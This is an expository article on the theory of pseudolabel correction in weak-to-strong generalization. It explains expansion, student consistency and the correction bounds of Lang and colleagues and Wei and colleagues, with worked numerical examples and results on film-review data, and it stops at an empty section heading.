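# Student consistency in pseudolabel-correction guarantees: why the theorems need it, how far it can be relaxed, and whether trained networks have it

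## Learning from imperfect labels, and why the student's own behaviour matters

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. The standard way to train one is on many inputs with correct labels, but these labels are expensive and take up experts' time. So practitioners often have another model or a crude hand-written rule label the inputs, then train on those labels, including the mistakes. The labelling model or rule is called the teacher, the model trained on its output is the student, and the labels are pseudolabels, since they stand in for the true ones.

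In practice, a student trained on a teacher's imperfect labels often matches the true labels better than the teacher does, an effect known as pseudolabel correction. One family of theorems guarantees this effect under two conditions. The data must be well connected, in a sense called expansion, and the student must be consistent, meaning that it gives similar inputs the same label. Consistency is a condition on the trained student, and the theorems either assume it or include it in the training objective.

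### A two-word teacher

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a simple teacher to classify film reviews from a public IMDb collection as positive or negative. The teacher outputs positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. It labels about 6% of the reviews, and the student trains only on those.

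Reviews that the teacher labels correctly are its good points, and reviews that it labels wrongly are its bad points. One bad point is a review by someone who did not enjoy the film at all and called watching it "an incredible burden". The teacher error α is the fraction of bad points among the labelled inputs of a class. Lang and colleagues keep a separate figure for each class because the errors fall unevenly: α is 0.11 for the negative reviews and 0.33 for the positive ones. (People who liked a film evidently still find uses for the word "horrible".)

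Much of the theory of wrong labels assumes that a random process flips them, so the flips average out in a large sample. That theory doesn't help here because the teacher is a fixed function of the text, so a review it mislabels gets the same wrong label every time. With more data, the student only learns more precisely how the teacher labels reviews.

The student's weak error is how often it disagrees with the teacher's labels, and its true error is how often it disagrees with the true labels. Training can directly lower only the weak error, since nobody has the true labels. Correction means that the true error falls below α.

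Some bookkeeping shows how loosely the two rates are tied. Suppose the teacher labels 100 reviews of one class and gets 10 wrong, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 12 of the 100. With only two possible labels, each disagreement either repairs a bad point or spoils a good one. If r of them are repairs, the student still has 10 − r of the teacher's mistakes and adds 12 − r of its own, which makes 22 − 2r in all. That could be 22 mistakes or 2. In general, for two classes,

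true error = α + weak error − 2 × (share of inputs repaired).

If the student makes no repairs, its error is α plus the weak error. This sum is an upper bound for any student, so it can never establish correction. The student's error falls below α only if more than half of its disagreements with the teacher are on bad points, so a theorem about correction has to give a reason why they would be.

### Supervisors weaker than the models they supervise

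The problem has become more important because AI developers expect to train models whose work people cannot check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human could reliably judge whether the code is safe to run, so human feedback on it would amount to pseudolabels with errors in them. To study this on a small scale, the OpenAI group fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the far smaller GPT-2. On language tasks, the student typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels. When predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents searched for better training methods.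 On a pair of small models, the agents raised the recovered share to 0.97, from the 0.23 that two human researchers had reached. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was within the noise. Students can therefore correct some of their teachers' errors, but how much they correct varies with the task and the models, and nobody supervising a stronger model will have true labels to measure it.

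### Neighbours and expansion

The theorems give every input x a neighbourhood N(x), the set of inputs close enough to x that they should have the same class. The theorist chooses what counts as close. For images, a simple choice is to call two pictures neighbours if their pixel values lie within some small distance of each other. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) widens this definition with data augmentation, the cropping, flipping and recolouring that engineers routinely apply to training images. It calls two images neighbours when the sets of their altered versions overlap.

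Lang and colleagues use paraphrases as neighbours for text. In their example, two paraphrases that preserve the meaning lead from the bad point about the "incredible burden" to a good point. The first uses neither of the teacher's words and changes the phrase to "a burden", on which the teacher abstains. The second changes it to "a horrible burden", which the teacher correctly labels negative.

All of this assumes that an input keeps its true class throughout its neighbourhood. The method would fail if paraphrasing often turned negative reviews into positive ones. Wei and colleagues allow a few exceptions, and define the separation error μ as the fraction of inputs whose true label changes under some allowed alteration. They expect μ to be tiny.

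A class expands with factor c if any group of its inputs, together with the group's neighbours in that class, holds at least c times the group's original share of the class, or else the whole class. Suppose the negative class has 100 reviews, ten of them bad points, and c is 3. The ten bad points and their neighbours must then number at least 30, so at least 20 good points have a bad neighbour. Any four of the bad points, with their neighbours, must number at least twelve, and since only ten points are bad, at least two of the twelve are good. If the ten bad points were neighbours only of one another, the factor for that group would be 1, and no correct label in the class could affect them.

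Definitions of expansion vary. Wei and colleagues require it from every set that makes up no more than a certain share of its class. Lang and colleagues require it from every set above a minimum share q, and they measure expansion from one part of the class into another, such as from good points into bad points. Their c is a ratio of shares. For example, if a set containing half of the good points has neighbours among 40% of the bad points, c for that set is 0.8. A c well below 1 can still be useful in their theorem.

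In every version, the links between neighbouring inputs run through the whole population of possible inputs, and a training set contains hardly any of those inputs. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with images generated by a network called BigGAN. For generated images that a classifier got wrong, they searched everything the network could produce for correctly classified neighbours. They found some close by, whereas the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. A correct label can therefore spread to a misclassified input only through how the student treats inputs it never saw in training.

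### The student that copies

The discussion so far has left out the student, but the student's behaviour can prevent any improvement on the teacher. A student that reproduces the teacher's label on every input has zero weak error, the best possible score when training on pseudolabels, but its true error is exactly α, the same as the teacher's. Both errors stay the same however strongly the data expand.

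Such students are easy to build. A bag-of-words classifier gives each word a weight and classifies a review by the sign of its words' total weight. Trained on the two-word labels, it can reproduce the teacher's labels by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. When Lang and colleagues trained one, it scored 89.5% for the negative class and 67.1% for the positive class on the labelled reviews, matching the teacher to one decimal place. It classified every review on which the teacher had abstained as negative.

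They also trained a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network, here SentenceBERT, computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Like the bag-of-words classifier, this one computes only a weighted sum, but it has no separate weight for "incredible". The embeddings of "an incredible burden" and "a horrible burden" are presumably close together, so weights that make one of them positive will tend to make the other positive as well. A classifier that fit the teacher's mistake on the first review would therefore tend to make a new mistake on the second. This student never matched the pseudolabels exactly. It was more accurate than its teacher on the labelled negative reviews, but not reliably so on the positive ones.

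The reviews, their paraphrases and the teacher were the same for both students, so a condition on the data alone cannot separate the student that corrects from the student that copies. (Lang and colleagues do let the student in part of the way, by asking for expansion only from sets that some student of the chosen type could produce. A particular student of that type may still copy.)

Copying also happens outside toy models. In the OpenAI experiments, Burns and colleagues found that student and teacher consistently gave the same answer at a high rate. This rate was often noticeably above the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the teacher's errors. They also expected that, with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the weak labels would imitate the teacher perfectly. However, their larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less than their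 smaller ones did, even though a larger model has more capacity to copy. The theorems need a name and a measure for whatever property of the larger students made them copy fewer errors.

### Consistency

A copier labels the incredible burden positive and the horrible one negative, because the teacher does. The same happens wherever a bad point has a good neighbour in its class. The teacher labels the two differently, so the copier does too. A student that always gave neighbours the same label could not copy the teacher there. It would have to choose one of the two labels for both points, and when the data expand, choosing the wrong ones lowers its agreement with the teacher on many good points. Wei and colleagues use a counting argument to turn this into a bound on the true error.

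The missing condition is therefore a property of the student. A student f is consistent at a point x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x). The inconsistent mass ρ is the probability of drawing an input at which the student is not consistent. Many papers call a consistent student "robust at x" or "adversarially robust at x", because the condition must hold even for a neighbour chosen by an adversary.

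The definition of consistency does not involve the true labels, so an engineer can test for it on unlabelled inputs. For the same reason, consistency does not guarantee accuracy by itself. A student that calls every review positive is consistent everywhere and wrong about every negative review. The theorems therefore need both low weak error, which ties the student to the teacher's mostly correct labels, and consistency, which stops the student from copying the teacher's mistakes.

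Correction has other explanations. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives it from the student having too few training examples to reproduce its teacher. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives it from pre-training that starts the student close enough to the truth.

The expansion theorems have come to require less consistency over the years. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) considered examples with two descriptions, such as the words on a web page and the words in the links that point to it. They assumed that either description alone determines the class and that the two never conflict. Two examples that share a description must then share a label, so consistency holds by construction. In *Co-Training and Expansion*, Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004) replaced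 the assumption that the two descriptions are independent within each class with a much weaker one, expansion, which they adapted from the study of well-connected graphs.

Neural networks offer no such construction. Wei and colleagues, whose analysis first appeared in 2020, added a penalty to the training objective on the share of inputs where the student is inconsistent. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the student to be inconsistent on at most a share μ of inputs, the same limit it sets for the true labelling. Both papers count an input as inconsistent if the student gives even one altered version of it a different label, so the student has to be adversarially robust at nearly every point.

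Lang and colleagues relaxed this requirement in 2024 because students correct their teachers in practice without any adversarial training. They count a student as consistent at a point if it gives a different label to at most a tolerated share η of the point's neighbours. The student then only needs a low average inconsistency γ, the probability that it gives different labels to a random input and a random neighbour of that input. A student can meet this condition even if every input has an adversarial neighbour. However, the data must satisfy a stronger form of expansion, which still holds when any η share of the links between neighbours is ignored.

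The stricter condition is still used alongside the looser one. *COSMOS* (2026) trains models jointly across separate devices that exchange only pseudolabels, and its guarantee relies on expansion and robustness over transformed inputs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies the strict form of Lang and colleagues' bound to a network that outlines cell nuclei in brain images. It reports an upper bound of 0.32 on the error and an observed error of 0.17.

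## How a consistent student is forced to correct its teacher

Lang and colleagues prove their correction theorem separately for each class. Within a class, the proof considers only the inputs that the teacher labels, of which a share α are bad points and the remaining 1 − α are good points. The first step is arithmetic that holds for every student, consistent or not, and leaves one unknown, the share of bad points that the student gets right. Consistency and expansion together then set a minimum for that share. The proof below uses the strict definition of consistency, and the proof for the looser definition has the same structure.

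### The bookkeeping

Call the unknown share s, so that the student's repairs make up a share αs of all inputs. For two classes, the relation that governed the hundred reviews then reads

true error = weak error + α − 2αs.

With three or more classes, a student can disagree with the teacher on a bad point and still be wrong. If the teacher labels a photograph of a wolf "fox" and the student labels it "dog", the weak error rises but the student has repaired nothing. The true error is then lower than the right-hand side, by the share of such inputs, so in general

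true error ≤ weak error + α − 2αs.

The factor of 2 appears because each repair both removes one of the teacher's mistakes and accounts for one of the student's disagreements with the teacher, which would otherwise count as a possible new mistake. The student therefore beats the teacher whenever its weak error is below 2αs. An engineer can measure the weak error on held-out inputs and might estimate α from a small sample with true labels. But s depends on what the student does at the teacher's mistakes, and nobody knows where those are, so the theorem has to supply a lower limit for s by other means.

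### Where consistency enters

Let v be the share of good points at which the student is both right and consistent. Suppose the review containing "a horrible burden" is one of these points. The teacher correctly labels it negative, and so does the student. Because the student is consistent there, it also labels every paraphrase of that review negative, including the one containing "an incredible burden", which is a bad point. That paraphrase also belongs to the negative class, so the student is right on a review whose pseudolabel is wrong.

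The same reasoning covers every bad point with at least one neighbour in the set, even if the student isn't consistent at the bad point itself. The proof needs no chain of neighbours, because the correct label only has to pass from a good point to its direct neighbours.

Expansion determines how many bad points the set reaches. In this theorem it runs from the good points into the bad ones: a set that holds a share v of the good points must have neighbours among at least a share cv of the bad points. The student is right on all of those neighbours, so

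s ≥ cv.

Here c cannot exceed 1, because the set of all good points has share 1 and can reach at most all the bad points.

The two conditions are needed only for this inequality. If the student were not consistent on the set, the set would have just as many bad neighbours, but the student could label all of them wrongly, so s could be zero. Without expansion, a consistent student would carry its correct labels to other good points but to few or no bad ones.

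The theorem treats c as a given property of the data and the type of student, and doesn't explain why c should be large for real data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds a further result on the theorem and attributes expansion to "overlap" points, which are inputs that contain both a pattern simple enough for the teacher and a harder one that only the student can use.

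### Why small sets are exempt

The theorem requires expansion only for sets that hold more than a share q of the good points. If every set of good points had to expand, a single good review with no mislabelled paraphrase would violate the requirement, and any large collection of reviews contains some of those.

Because of the exemption, s ≥ cv does not follow when the set of good points on which the student is right and consistent is too small for the expansion condition to apply. Lang and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that the student disagrees with the teacher, is inconsistent, or both, on at most a fraction 1 − q − α of inputs.

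To see why this works, note that a good point can fail to be in the set only if the student is wrong there, which means that it disagrees with the teacher, or is inconsistent there. Such points make up at most 1 − q − α of all inputs. The good points make up 1 − α, so at least a share q of all inputs remains in the set. As a share of the good points alone, that is at least q/(1 − α), which is more than q. (The published proof multiplies by 1 − α at this step where it should divide. The conclusion is unaffected.)

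The precondition is mild. With a teacher error of 20% and a q of 0.1, it allows the student to disagree with the teacher or be inconsistent on up to 70% of the inputs. It exists mainly to exclude students like the one that calls every review positive. On the negative reviews, that student agrees with the teacher only on the teacher's mistakes, so its weak error is 80%, above the 70% limit.

### An example with 1,000 inputs

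Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 inputs of one class and gets 800 right and 200 wrong, so α is 20%. There are two possible labels, and c is 0.9. The student is right and consistent on 95% of the good points and wrong on the rest.

The 95% amounts to 760 good points. By expansion, at least 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of the bad points, or 171, are neighbours of these good points. The student is right on all 171. In the worst case, it gets no other bad point right.

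| | Inputs | Student right | Student wrong | Student disagrees with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good points | 800 | 760 | 40 | 40 |
| Bad points | 200 | 171 | 29 | 171 |
| All | 1,000 | 931 | 69 | 211 |

The student's true error is 6.9%, about a third of the teacher's 20%. Its weak error is 21.1%, so the accounting relation gives the same true error, 21.1% + 20% − 2 × 17.1% = 6.9%.

If the student had repaired all 200 bad points instead, its true error would have been lower, at 4%, but its weak error would have been higher, at 24%. A better student can therefore have a higher weak error. A student with no mistakes would disagree with the teacher on exactly the 200 bad points, so its weak error would be 20%.

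Training on pseudolabels pushes the weak error down, but it still helps because consistency limits how far that error can fall. Suppose the student in the example is consistent everywhere, and right on a share v of the good points that is larger than q. It disagrees with the teacher on 800(1 − v) good points and at least 180v bad points, or at least 800 − 620v points in total. This bound is lowest at v = 100%, where it equals 180, so no consistent student of this kind can get its weak error below 18%.

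A consistent student can approach the 18% limit on weak error only by getting more good points right. Each good point it gets wrong adds one disagreement with the teacher but lowers the minimum number of repairs by only 0.225. Training that lowers its weak error towards 18% therefore forces it to repair more of the bad points. At the limit, the student is right on every good point, repairs 180 bad ones and has a true error of 2%. The training labels contain the same 200 mistakes throughout, but a student that has to treat neighbours alike can reproduce them only by getting a larger number of good points wrong.

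### The copying student, revisited

A copier escapes this trade by being inconsistent at every good point that has a bad neighbour in its class. It is consistent only at the good points with no such neighbour, and these reach none of the bad points. Any set with more than a share q of the good points must reach a share of the bad points at least c times as large as its share of the good points. The copier is therefore consistent on at most a share q of the good points and inconsistent on at least 1 − q.

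A copier must therefore be inconsistent on at least a fraction 1 − q of the good points. In the example, q is 0.1, so the copier is inconsistent on at least 720 of the 800 good points. The precondition allows at most 700 inconsistent inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to the copier. The same holds for any q above zero, because the copier is inconsistent on at least a fraction (1 − q)(1 − α) of all inputs, which exceeds the limit of 1 − q − α by qα.

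In a proposition in the conference version of the paper, Lang and colleagues state that the expansion condition fails if the student's model class includes any model that copies the teacher exactly. This claim is slightly too strong. They prove that the copier's consistent good points reach no bad points, which contradicts expansion only if those points make up more than a share q. If they make up less, expansion can hold and the copier is a very inconsistent student.

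The difference matters for large neural networks, which can fit almost any set of labels. Read literally, the proposition would exclude them from the theorem, because some setting of their weights copies the teacher. On the corrected reading, only the trained network has to be consistent, so the ability to copy the teacher does not by itself exclude a network.

Lang and colleagues also describe a tradeoff in choosing a student. The value of c is set by the worst set that any student of the chosen type could produce. A richer type may lower c because it includes more students, some of which nearly copy the teacher. It may also lower the weak error, because a richer student fits the labels more closely. The first effect weakens the guarantee and the second strengthens it, which fits earlier experiments in which neither rich nor restricted students were always better.

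### The full bound

The inequality s ≥ cv still contains v, which nobody can measure without the true labels. Lang and colleagues remove it by expressing everything in terms of the true error. Call the true error p and the inconsistent mass in the class ρ. The student is right on a share 1 − p of the inputs, so it is right and consistent on at least 1 − p − ρ. At most αs of these are bad points, and the remainder are the good points in the set, so

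(1 − α)v ≥ 1 − p − ρ − αs.

Combining this with s ≥ cv and solving for s gives

s ≥ c′(1 − p − ρ), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα).

For a fully consistent student, this means that its accuracy on the teacher's mistakes is at least c′ times its accuracy overall. Putting this minimum into the accounting relation and solving for p produces the theorem:

true error ≤ [weak error − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ] / (1 − 2c′α).

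In the example, c′ is 0.9/0.98, or about 0.918. With a weak error of 21.1% and no inconsistency, the bound is 6.9%, exactly the student's true error, so no smaller bound could be proved from α, c and the weak error alone.

The formula gives 11.5% for the student that repaired all 200 bad points, although its actual error was 4%. They differ because the weak error rises by the same amount whether the student repairs a bad point or spoils a good one. Another consistent student could have the same weak error of 24% and be wrong on 11.5% of the inputs.

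The formula guarantees that a consistent student has a true error below α whenever its weak error is below 2c′α(1 − α). This threshold is 29.4% in the example, so a consistent student with a weak error between 18% and 29.4% is certain to be more accurate than its teacher. Inconsistency weakens the guarantee, and in the example each percentage point of inconsistent inputs adds about 0.58 percentage points to the bound.

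Lang and colleagues also give a simpler version with a tighter precondition, under which the student is right and consistent on at least three quarters of the good points. The student then repairs at least 0.75c of the bad points, and the true error is at most the weak error plus α(1 − 1.5c), plus a term for inconsistent inputs. In the example, this looser bound is 14.1%, still under 20%. Without any condition on the student, the best available bound was the weak error plus α, or 41.1%.

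The bound also contains the original co-training result of Blum and Mitchell as a special case. The teacher sees one of the two descriptions and the student sees the other. If two examples count as neighbours when they share the student's description, ρ is zero. Because the descriptions are independent within each class, the bad points are a fair sample of the class from the student's side, and the student gets the same share of them right as it does of the good points. This makes c equal to 1 and q equal to 0, and the bound becomes

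true error ≤ (weak error − α) / (1 − 2α),

which is the formula Blum and Mitchell proved in 1998. A student whose weak error equals α would then make no mistakes at all. Wei and colleagues count in the other direction, from the student's mistakes on bad points to the good points around them, and reach a different bound.

### The film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on the film reviews and the two-word teacher. The data consist of 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. They trained the student, the linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, five times, each time on a different random 80% of the reviews that the teacher had labelled. They used the remaining 20% to decide when to stop training, based on the student's agreement with the teacher's labels. Many similar studies stop when accuracy on the true labels peaks, which improves the results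 considerably but requires labels that the method is supposed to do without. Lang and colleagues avoided this, and they did not tune the training settings.

To estimate c, they needed good neighbours for the bad reviews, which they generated with the two-step paraphrase that turned "an incredible burden" into "a horrible burden". A paraphrasing model did the first step, and GPT-4 did the second by rewriting one randomly chosen sentence. They repeated the process until the paraphrases had kept their class according to a classifier trained on true labels, which is itself wrong on about 10.6% of reviews.

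For each trained student, they took the set of good reviews that it gets right, then divided the share of bad reviews whose rewritten version falls in the set by the share of all good reviews that belong to the set. This ratio estimates the set's expansion, and they used the smallest ratio over the five runs as c.

This estimate of c may be too low or too high. It may be too low because it checks only one rewritten version of each bad review and misses any others that fall in the set. It may be too high because the theorem is about the worst set that any student of this type could produce, which five runs are unlikely to find. Finding that set exactly is computationally infeasible. The measurement also requires knowing which reviews are good and which are bad, so it can test the theorem on data with true labels but cannot provide a guarantee for data without them.

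The weak and true errors below are the worst of the five runs. The bound uses the formula with c′, computed from the other columns.

| Class | Teacher error α | Expansion c | Weak error | Bound on true error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews (class 0) | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive reviews (class 1) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

For the negative reviews, the bound of 0.05 is less than half the teacher's error, and the student's true error was 0.04 in its worst run. For the positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and the student's worst run was slightly less accurate than the teacher. The bound is therefore below the teacher's error only for the class in which the student reliably improved on its teacher.

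The formula also shows what went wrong with the positive reviews. Given their α and c, it guarantees correction only when the weak error is below 0.26, and the student's weak error was 0.29. At that error, c would have had to be at least 0.56, but it was 0.50. If the worst weak error and the worst true error came from the same run, the accounting relation implies that the student repaired about 41% of the mislabelled positive reviews, compared with about 86% of the negative ones. It also spoiled slightly more correctly labelled positive reviews than it repaired mislabelled ones.

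This test does not account for inconsistency, however. Lang and colleagues explain in an appendix that they left the inconsistency term out of the bounds because they wanted to show that expansion is present. The values in the table are therefore those the theorem would give for a student that is consistent at every labelled review, and including the term could only raise them.

For the negative reviews, the full bound is about 0.05 + 0.23ρ, where ρ is the fraction of reviews on which the student is inconsistent. This stays below the teacher's 0.11 as long as ρ is less than about 26%. For the positive reviews, the guarantee already fails, and inconsistency would only raise the bound further, to about 0.37 + 0.65ρ. The 26% limit may be hard to meet, because under the strict definition a single paraphrase can make a review count as inconsistent. A paraphrasing model can generate a very large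 number of paraphrases, and a review that the student finds borderline will probably have at least one that changes the student's prediction.

The close match between 0.05 and 0.04 doesn't show that the student is consistent either. Consistency is needed to guarantee that s is at least cv, but an inconsistent student can also reach that level by getting most of the bad reviews right while changing its label on a few odd paraphrases of each. The experiment supports the expansion half of the theorem, on one data set with one teacher and a linear student, but it doesn't measure the student's consistency.

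## Consistency as a term in the training objective

Wei and colleagues train their student to be consistent, whereas Lang and colleagues did not measure their student's consistency. The training objective is a weighted sum of the student's disagreement with the pseudolabels and its inconsistency, and the theorem bounds the true error of any student that minimises this sum.

### Altered inputs and neighbours

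A training penalty has to use points that an engineer can generate from a single input, so Wei and colleagues start from a set of augmentations and a small distance r. B(x) is the set of points within distance r of some augmented version of x. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets overlap, and N(x) is the set of x's neighbours. Without augmentation, B(x) is a ball of radius r around x, and N(x) is a ball of radius 2r.

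The penalty R(G) is the share of inputs x for which the student G labels some point in B(x) differently from x. It is the inconsistent mass from the earlier sections, with B in place of N.

Consistency over the smaller sets is enough to make neighbours agree. Suppose x and x′ are neighbours, and z is a point in both B(x) and B(x′). A student that is consistent at both x and x′ gives z the same label as each of them, so x and x′ have the same label. This argument needs consistency at both inputs, whereas in Lang and colleagues' proof, consistency over N at the good point was enough.

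### The objective and its guarantee

The student minimises

L = (c+1)/(c−1) × weak error + 2c/(c−1) × R(G) − α,

where c is the expansion factor and α the teacher error, here averaged over all classes. Subtracting α has no effect on training, because α is the same for every student. It is there so that L can serve as a bound: Wei and colleagues prove a lemma that the true error of any classifier is at most its value of L.

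If c = 5 and the teacher's error and the student's weak error are both 10%, then L = 1.5 × 10% + 2.5 × R(G) − 10% = 5% + 2.5 × R(G). A fully consistent student therefore has a true error of at most 5%. If the student is inconsistent on 2% of inputs, the bound rises to 10%, which equals the teacher's error, so it no longer guarantees improvement.

The lemma also limits how consistent a copier can be. A copier has zero weak error and a true error of 10%, so 2.5 × R(G) − 10% must be at least 10%, which means R(G) must be at least 8%. This minimum is far lower than in Lang and colleagues' setting, where every good point with a bad neighbour counts as inconsistent. Here, when two neighbours have different labels, only one of them has to be inconsistent, and it can be the bad point. Since bad points are scarce, a copier's R(G) can be fairly low.

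The theorem follows from the lemma by comparing the student with the true labelling. The true labelling disagrees with the teacher only on the bad points, so its weak error is α. Its inconsistency is at most the separation error μ, by definition. The student that minimises L has a value no higher than the true labelling's, which gives

true error ≤ 2/(c−1) × α + 2c/(c−1) × μ.

For c = 5 and a teacher error of 10%, this is 5% + 2.5μ.

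The theorem assumes that the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class. It also assumes that c is above 3 for every set of inputs no larger than the set of mislabeled points in the worst class. The two assumptions are linked because a set holding a third of a class can at most triple before it fills the class. At c = 3 the factor 2/(c−1) equals 1, so the bound would be no lower than the teacher's error.

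The BigGAN experiment gives a rough check on whether such a value is plausible. The classifier there sorted images into ten broad groups, such as dogs, birds and boats, and misclassified 6.26% of them. Wei and colleagues took 200 images from each group and found a misclassified image within a fixed small distance of 20% of them. The mistakes therefore have a neighbourhood about 3.2 times their size. If every subset of the mistakes in every group expanded as much, the theorem's bound on the student's error would be 5.7% at best. A student trained on the classifier's labels, with a consistency penalty, reached 4.3%. It also corrected 67% of the misclassified neighbours found in the search, and did so more often for those closer to their starting image. However, the search tested only one set of mistakes, while the theorem needs expansion from all of its subsets, and the ratio of 3.2 is only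 slightly above the required 3.

### The proof by contradiction

The proof is easiest to follow for a fully consistent student whose weak error equals the teacher error. Suppose a class has 1,000 inputs, the teacher mislabels 100 of them, and c is 5. The student then disagrees with the teacher on exactly 100 inputs.

Suppose the student is still wrong on 30 of the bad points. By expansion, these 30 points and their neighbours total at least 150. At most 100 of them are bad, so at least 50 are good. The student gives each of these good points the same wrong label as its neighbour, so it disagrees with the teacher there. It also disagrees with the teacher on the 70 bad points it corrected. That makes at least 120 disagreements, which is a contradiction because the student has only 100.

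The same count shows that at most 25 bad points can remain unrepaired. At least 75 of the student's disagreements are therefore on bad points, and at most 25 are on good ones. The student makes at most 50 mistakes in total, which is the 5% in the bound.

This count allows the student more mistakes than it can make. It lets all 100 bad points be among the 150, but the 70 repaired ones cannot be, because a fully consistent student is wrong on every neighbour of a point it gets wrong. Once those are excluded, even one unrepaired bad point has at least four good neighbours that the student also gets wrong. Together with the other 99 bad points, that makes at least 103 disagreements. A fully consistent student with a weak error of 10% would therefore make no mistakes in this example, although the lemma guarantees only 5%.

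Inconsistent points weaken the argument in two ways. The student may be wrong at these points, and they may not take on their neighbours' label, which reduces the number of disagreements a mistake causes. The weight 2c/(c−1) on R(G) covers both effects. It is always more than 2, so any increase in R(G) raises the bound by more than twice that amount.

### The cost of larger neighbourhoods

Stronger alterations can raise c, because they make the sets B(x) larger and so more likely to overlap. Wei and colleagues suggest this is one reason aggressive augmentation works so well in practice. But if the alterations are too strong, some of them turn an input of one class into an input of another, which makes the true labelling inconsistent and raises μ.

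Wei and colleagues' example of bell-shaped classes makes this trade-off easy to calculate. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, and B(x) is a ball around x. In such a cloud, the set that gains the least from adding its neighbours is everything on one side of a flat cut, a fact known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. This gives the value of c for any radius. Suppose there are two classes with centres six standard deviations apart, and a teacher that mislabels 10% of each. The approximate values are:

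| Radius of B(x), in standard deviations | Expansion c | Separation error μ | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.75 | 5.9 | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 7.6 | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 1.5 | 9.6 | 6.5% | 17% |

Increasing the radius from 0.5 to 0.75 improves the guarantee. At 1.5 the classes expand almost as much as they can, but the balls cross the boundary between the classes so often that the bound is worse than the teacher's error. If the centres were further apart, the best radius would be larger.

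Both c and μ are properties of the data and the chosen alterations, so training the student changes neither. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025), which uses the theorem to motivate a method for data with rare classes, equates a small μ with a model that has low sensitivity to perturbations. But the model's sensitivity is R(G), which can be high even on data where μ is zero.

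### Whether the engineer has to know c

Lang and colleagues object that the weights in the objective contain c, so an engineer would have to know the expansion before training the student. Their own bound also contains c, but their theorem applies to a student trained in any way. Nobody can compute c exactly for real data, so the objection is serious for the theorem as Wei and colleagues state it.

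A small change to the objective removes most of the problem. Only the ratio of the two weights affects which student is best, and that ratio is 2c/(c+1). It is 1.5 at c = 3 and approaches 2 as c grows. Suppose the engineer simply minimises the weak error plus 2 × R(G). The true labelling scores at most α + 2μ on this sum, so the best student does too. Since the ratio in the lemma is never more than 2, the lemma then gives

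true error ≤ (c+1)/(c−1) × (α + 2μ) − α = 2/(c−1) × α + 2(c+1)/(c−1) × μ.

For c = 5, the factor on μ rises from 2.5 to 3, and nothing else changes. The engineer can therefore train the student without knowing c, but the data must still have c above 3, and calculating the bound still requires an estimate of c.

Lang and colleagues' second objection is that real data may not expand enough. Wei and colleagues' argument works only if the good neighbours of the student's unrepaired mistakes outnumber those mistakes. Lang and colleagues restated the theorem in their own terms and tested this requirement on the film reviews. Their measurements imply about 1.4 good neighbours per unrepaired mistake for the negative reviews but only about 0.65 for the positive ones, so the restated theorem does not apply to the positive class. They again checked only one neighbour per review, and they accept that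 a different choice of neighbourhood might meet the requirement. Their own theorem applies to the positive reviews but doesn't guarantee any correction there either.

### From training inputs to the population

The lemma and the theorem are about the whole population of inputs, but the student trains on a finite sample. In the Gaussian example with 10,000 dimensions, two inputs from the same class are typically about 141 standard deviations apart, while neighbours are at most 1.5 apart when the radius is 0.75. Practically no two training inputs are neighbours, so a method that passed labels between neighbouring training inputs would have almost no pairs to use. Such methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

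A neural network can do better because its weights determine its behaviour on inputs it never saw. Wei and colleagues use a measure called the all-layer margin, which two of them had introduced earlier. For a given network, input and label, the margin is the smallest combined disturbance to the outputs of all the layers that makes the network predict something other than that label. Each layer's disturbance is measured relative to the size of that layer's input. If the network already predicts something else, the margin is zero.

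For consistency, they take the smallest margin over all the altered versions in B(x), using the label that the network gives x itself. This robust margin is zero whenever some altered version gets a different label. It is large when the network gives every altered version the same label with room to spare. With high probability, the following holds for every network of a given shape and every threshold t, up to constants, logarithmic factors and a smaller term:

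The population value of R(G) is at most the share of training inputs with robust margin at most t, plus √w × (sum of the sizes of the weight matrices) / (t√n).

Here n is the number of training inputs and w is the width of the widest layer. The first term measures how consistent the network is on the training inputs. The second limits how much less consistent the network can be on other inputs, and this term halves when n quadruples. The training inputs need no true labels, so an engineer can collect more of them cheaply.

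A similar bound holds for the weak error, and together the two bounds give a version of the lemma in terms of training data alone. The number of inputs this version requires grows polynomially with the network's width and the size of its weights, a large improvement on exponential growth in the dimension.

The result describes how the error shrinks with more data, but its constants are unspecified, so it does not give a usable number for a particular network. It also requires the student to be consistent on its training inputs under the worst alteration in B(x). Random alterations may miss the worst one, which adversarial training tries to find.

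### Spreading labels to new subpopulations

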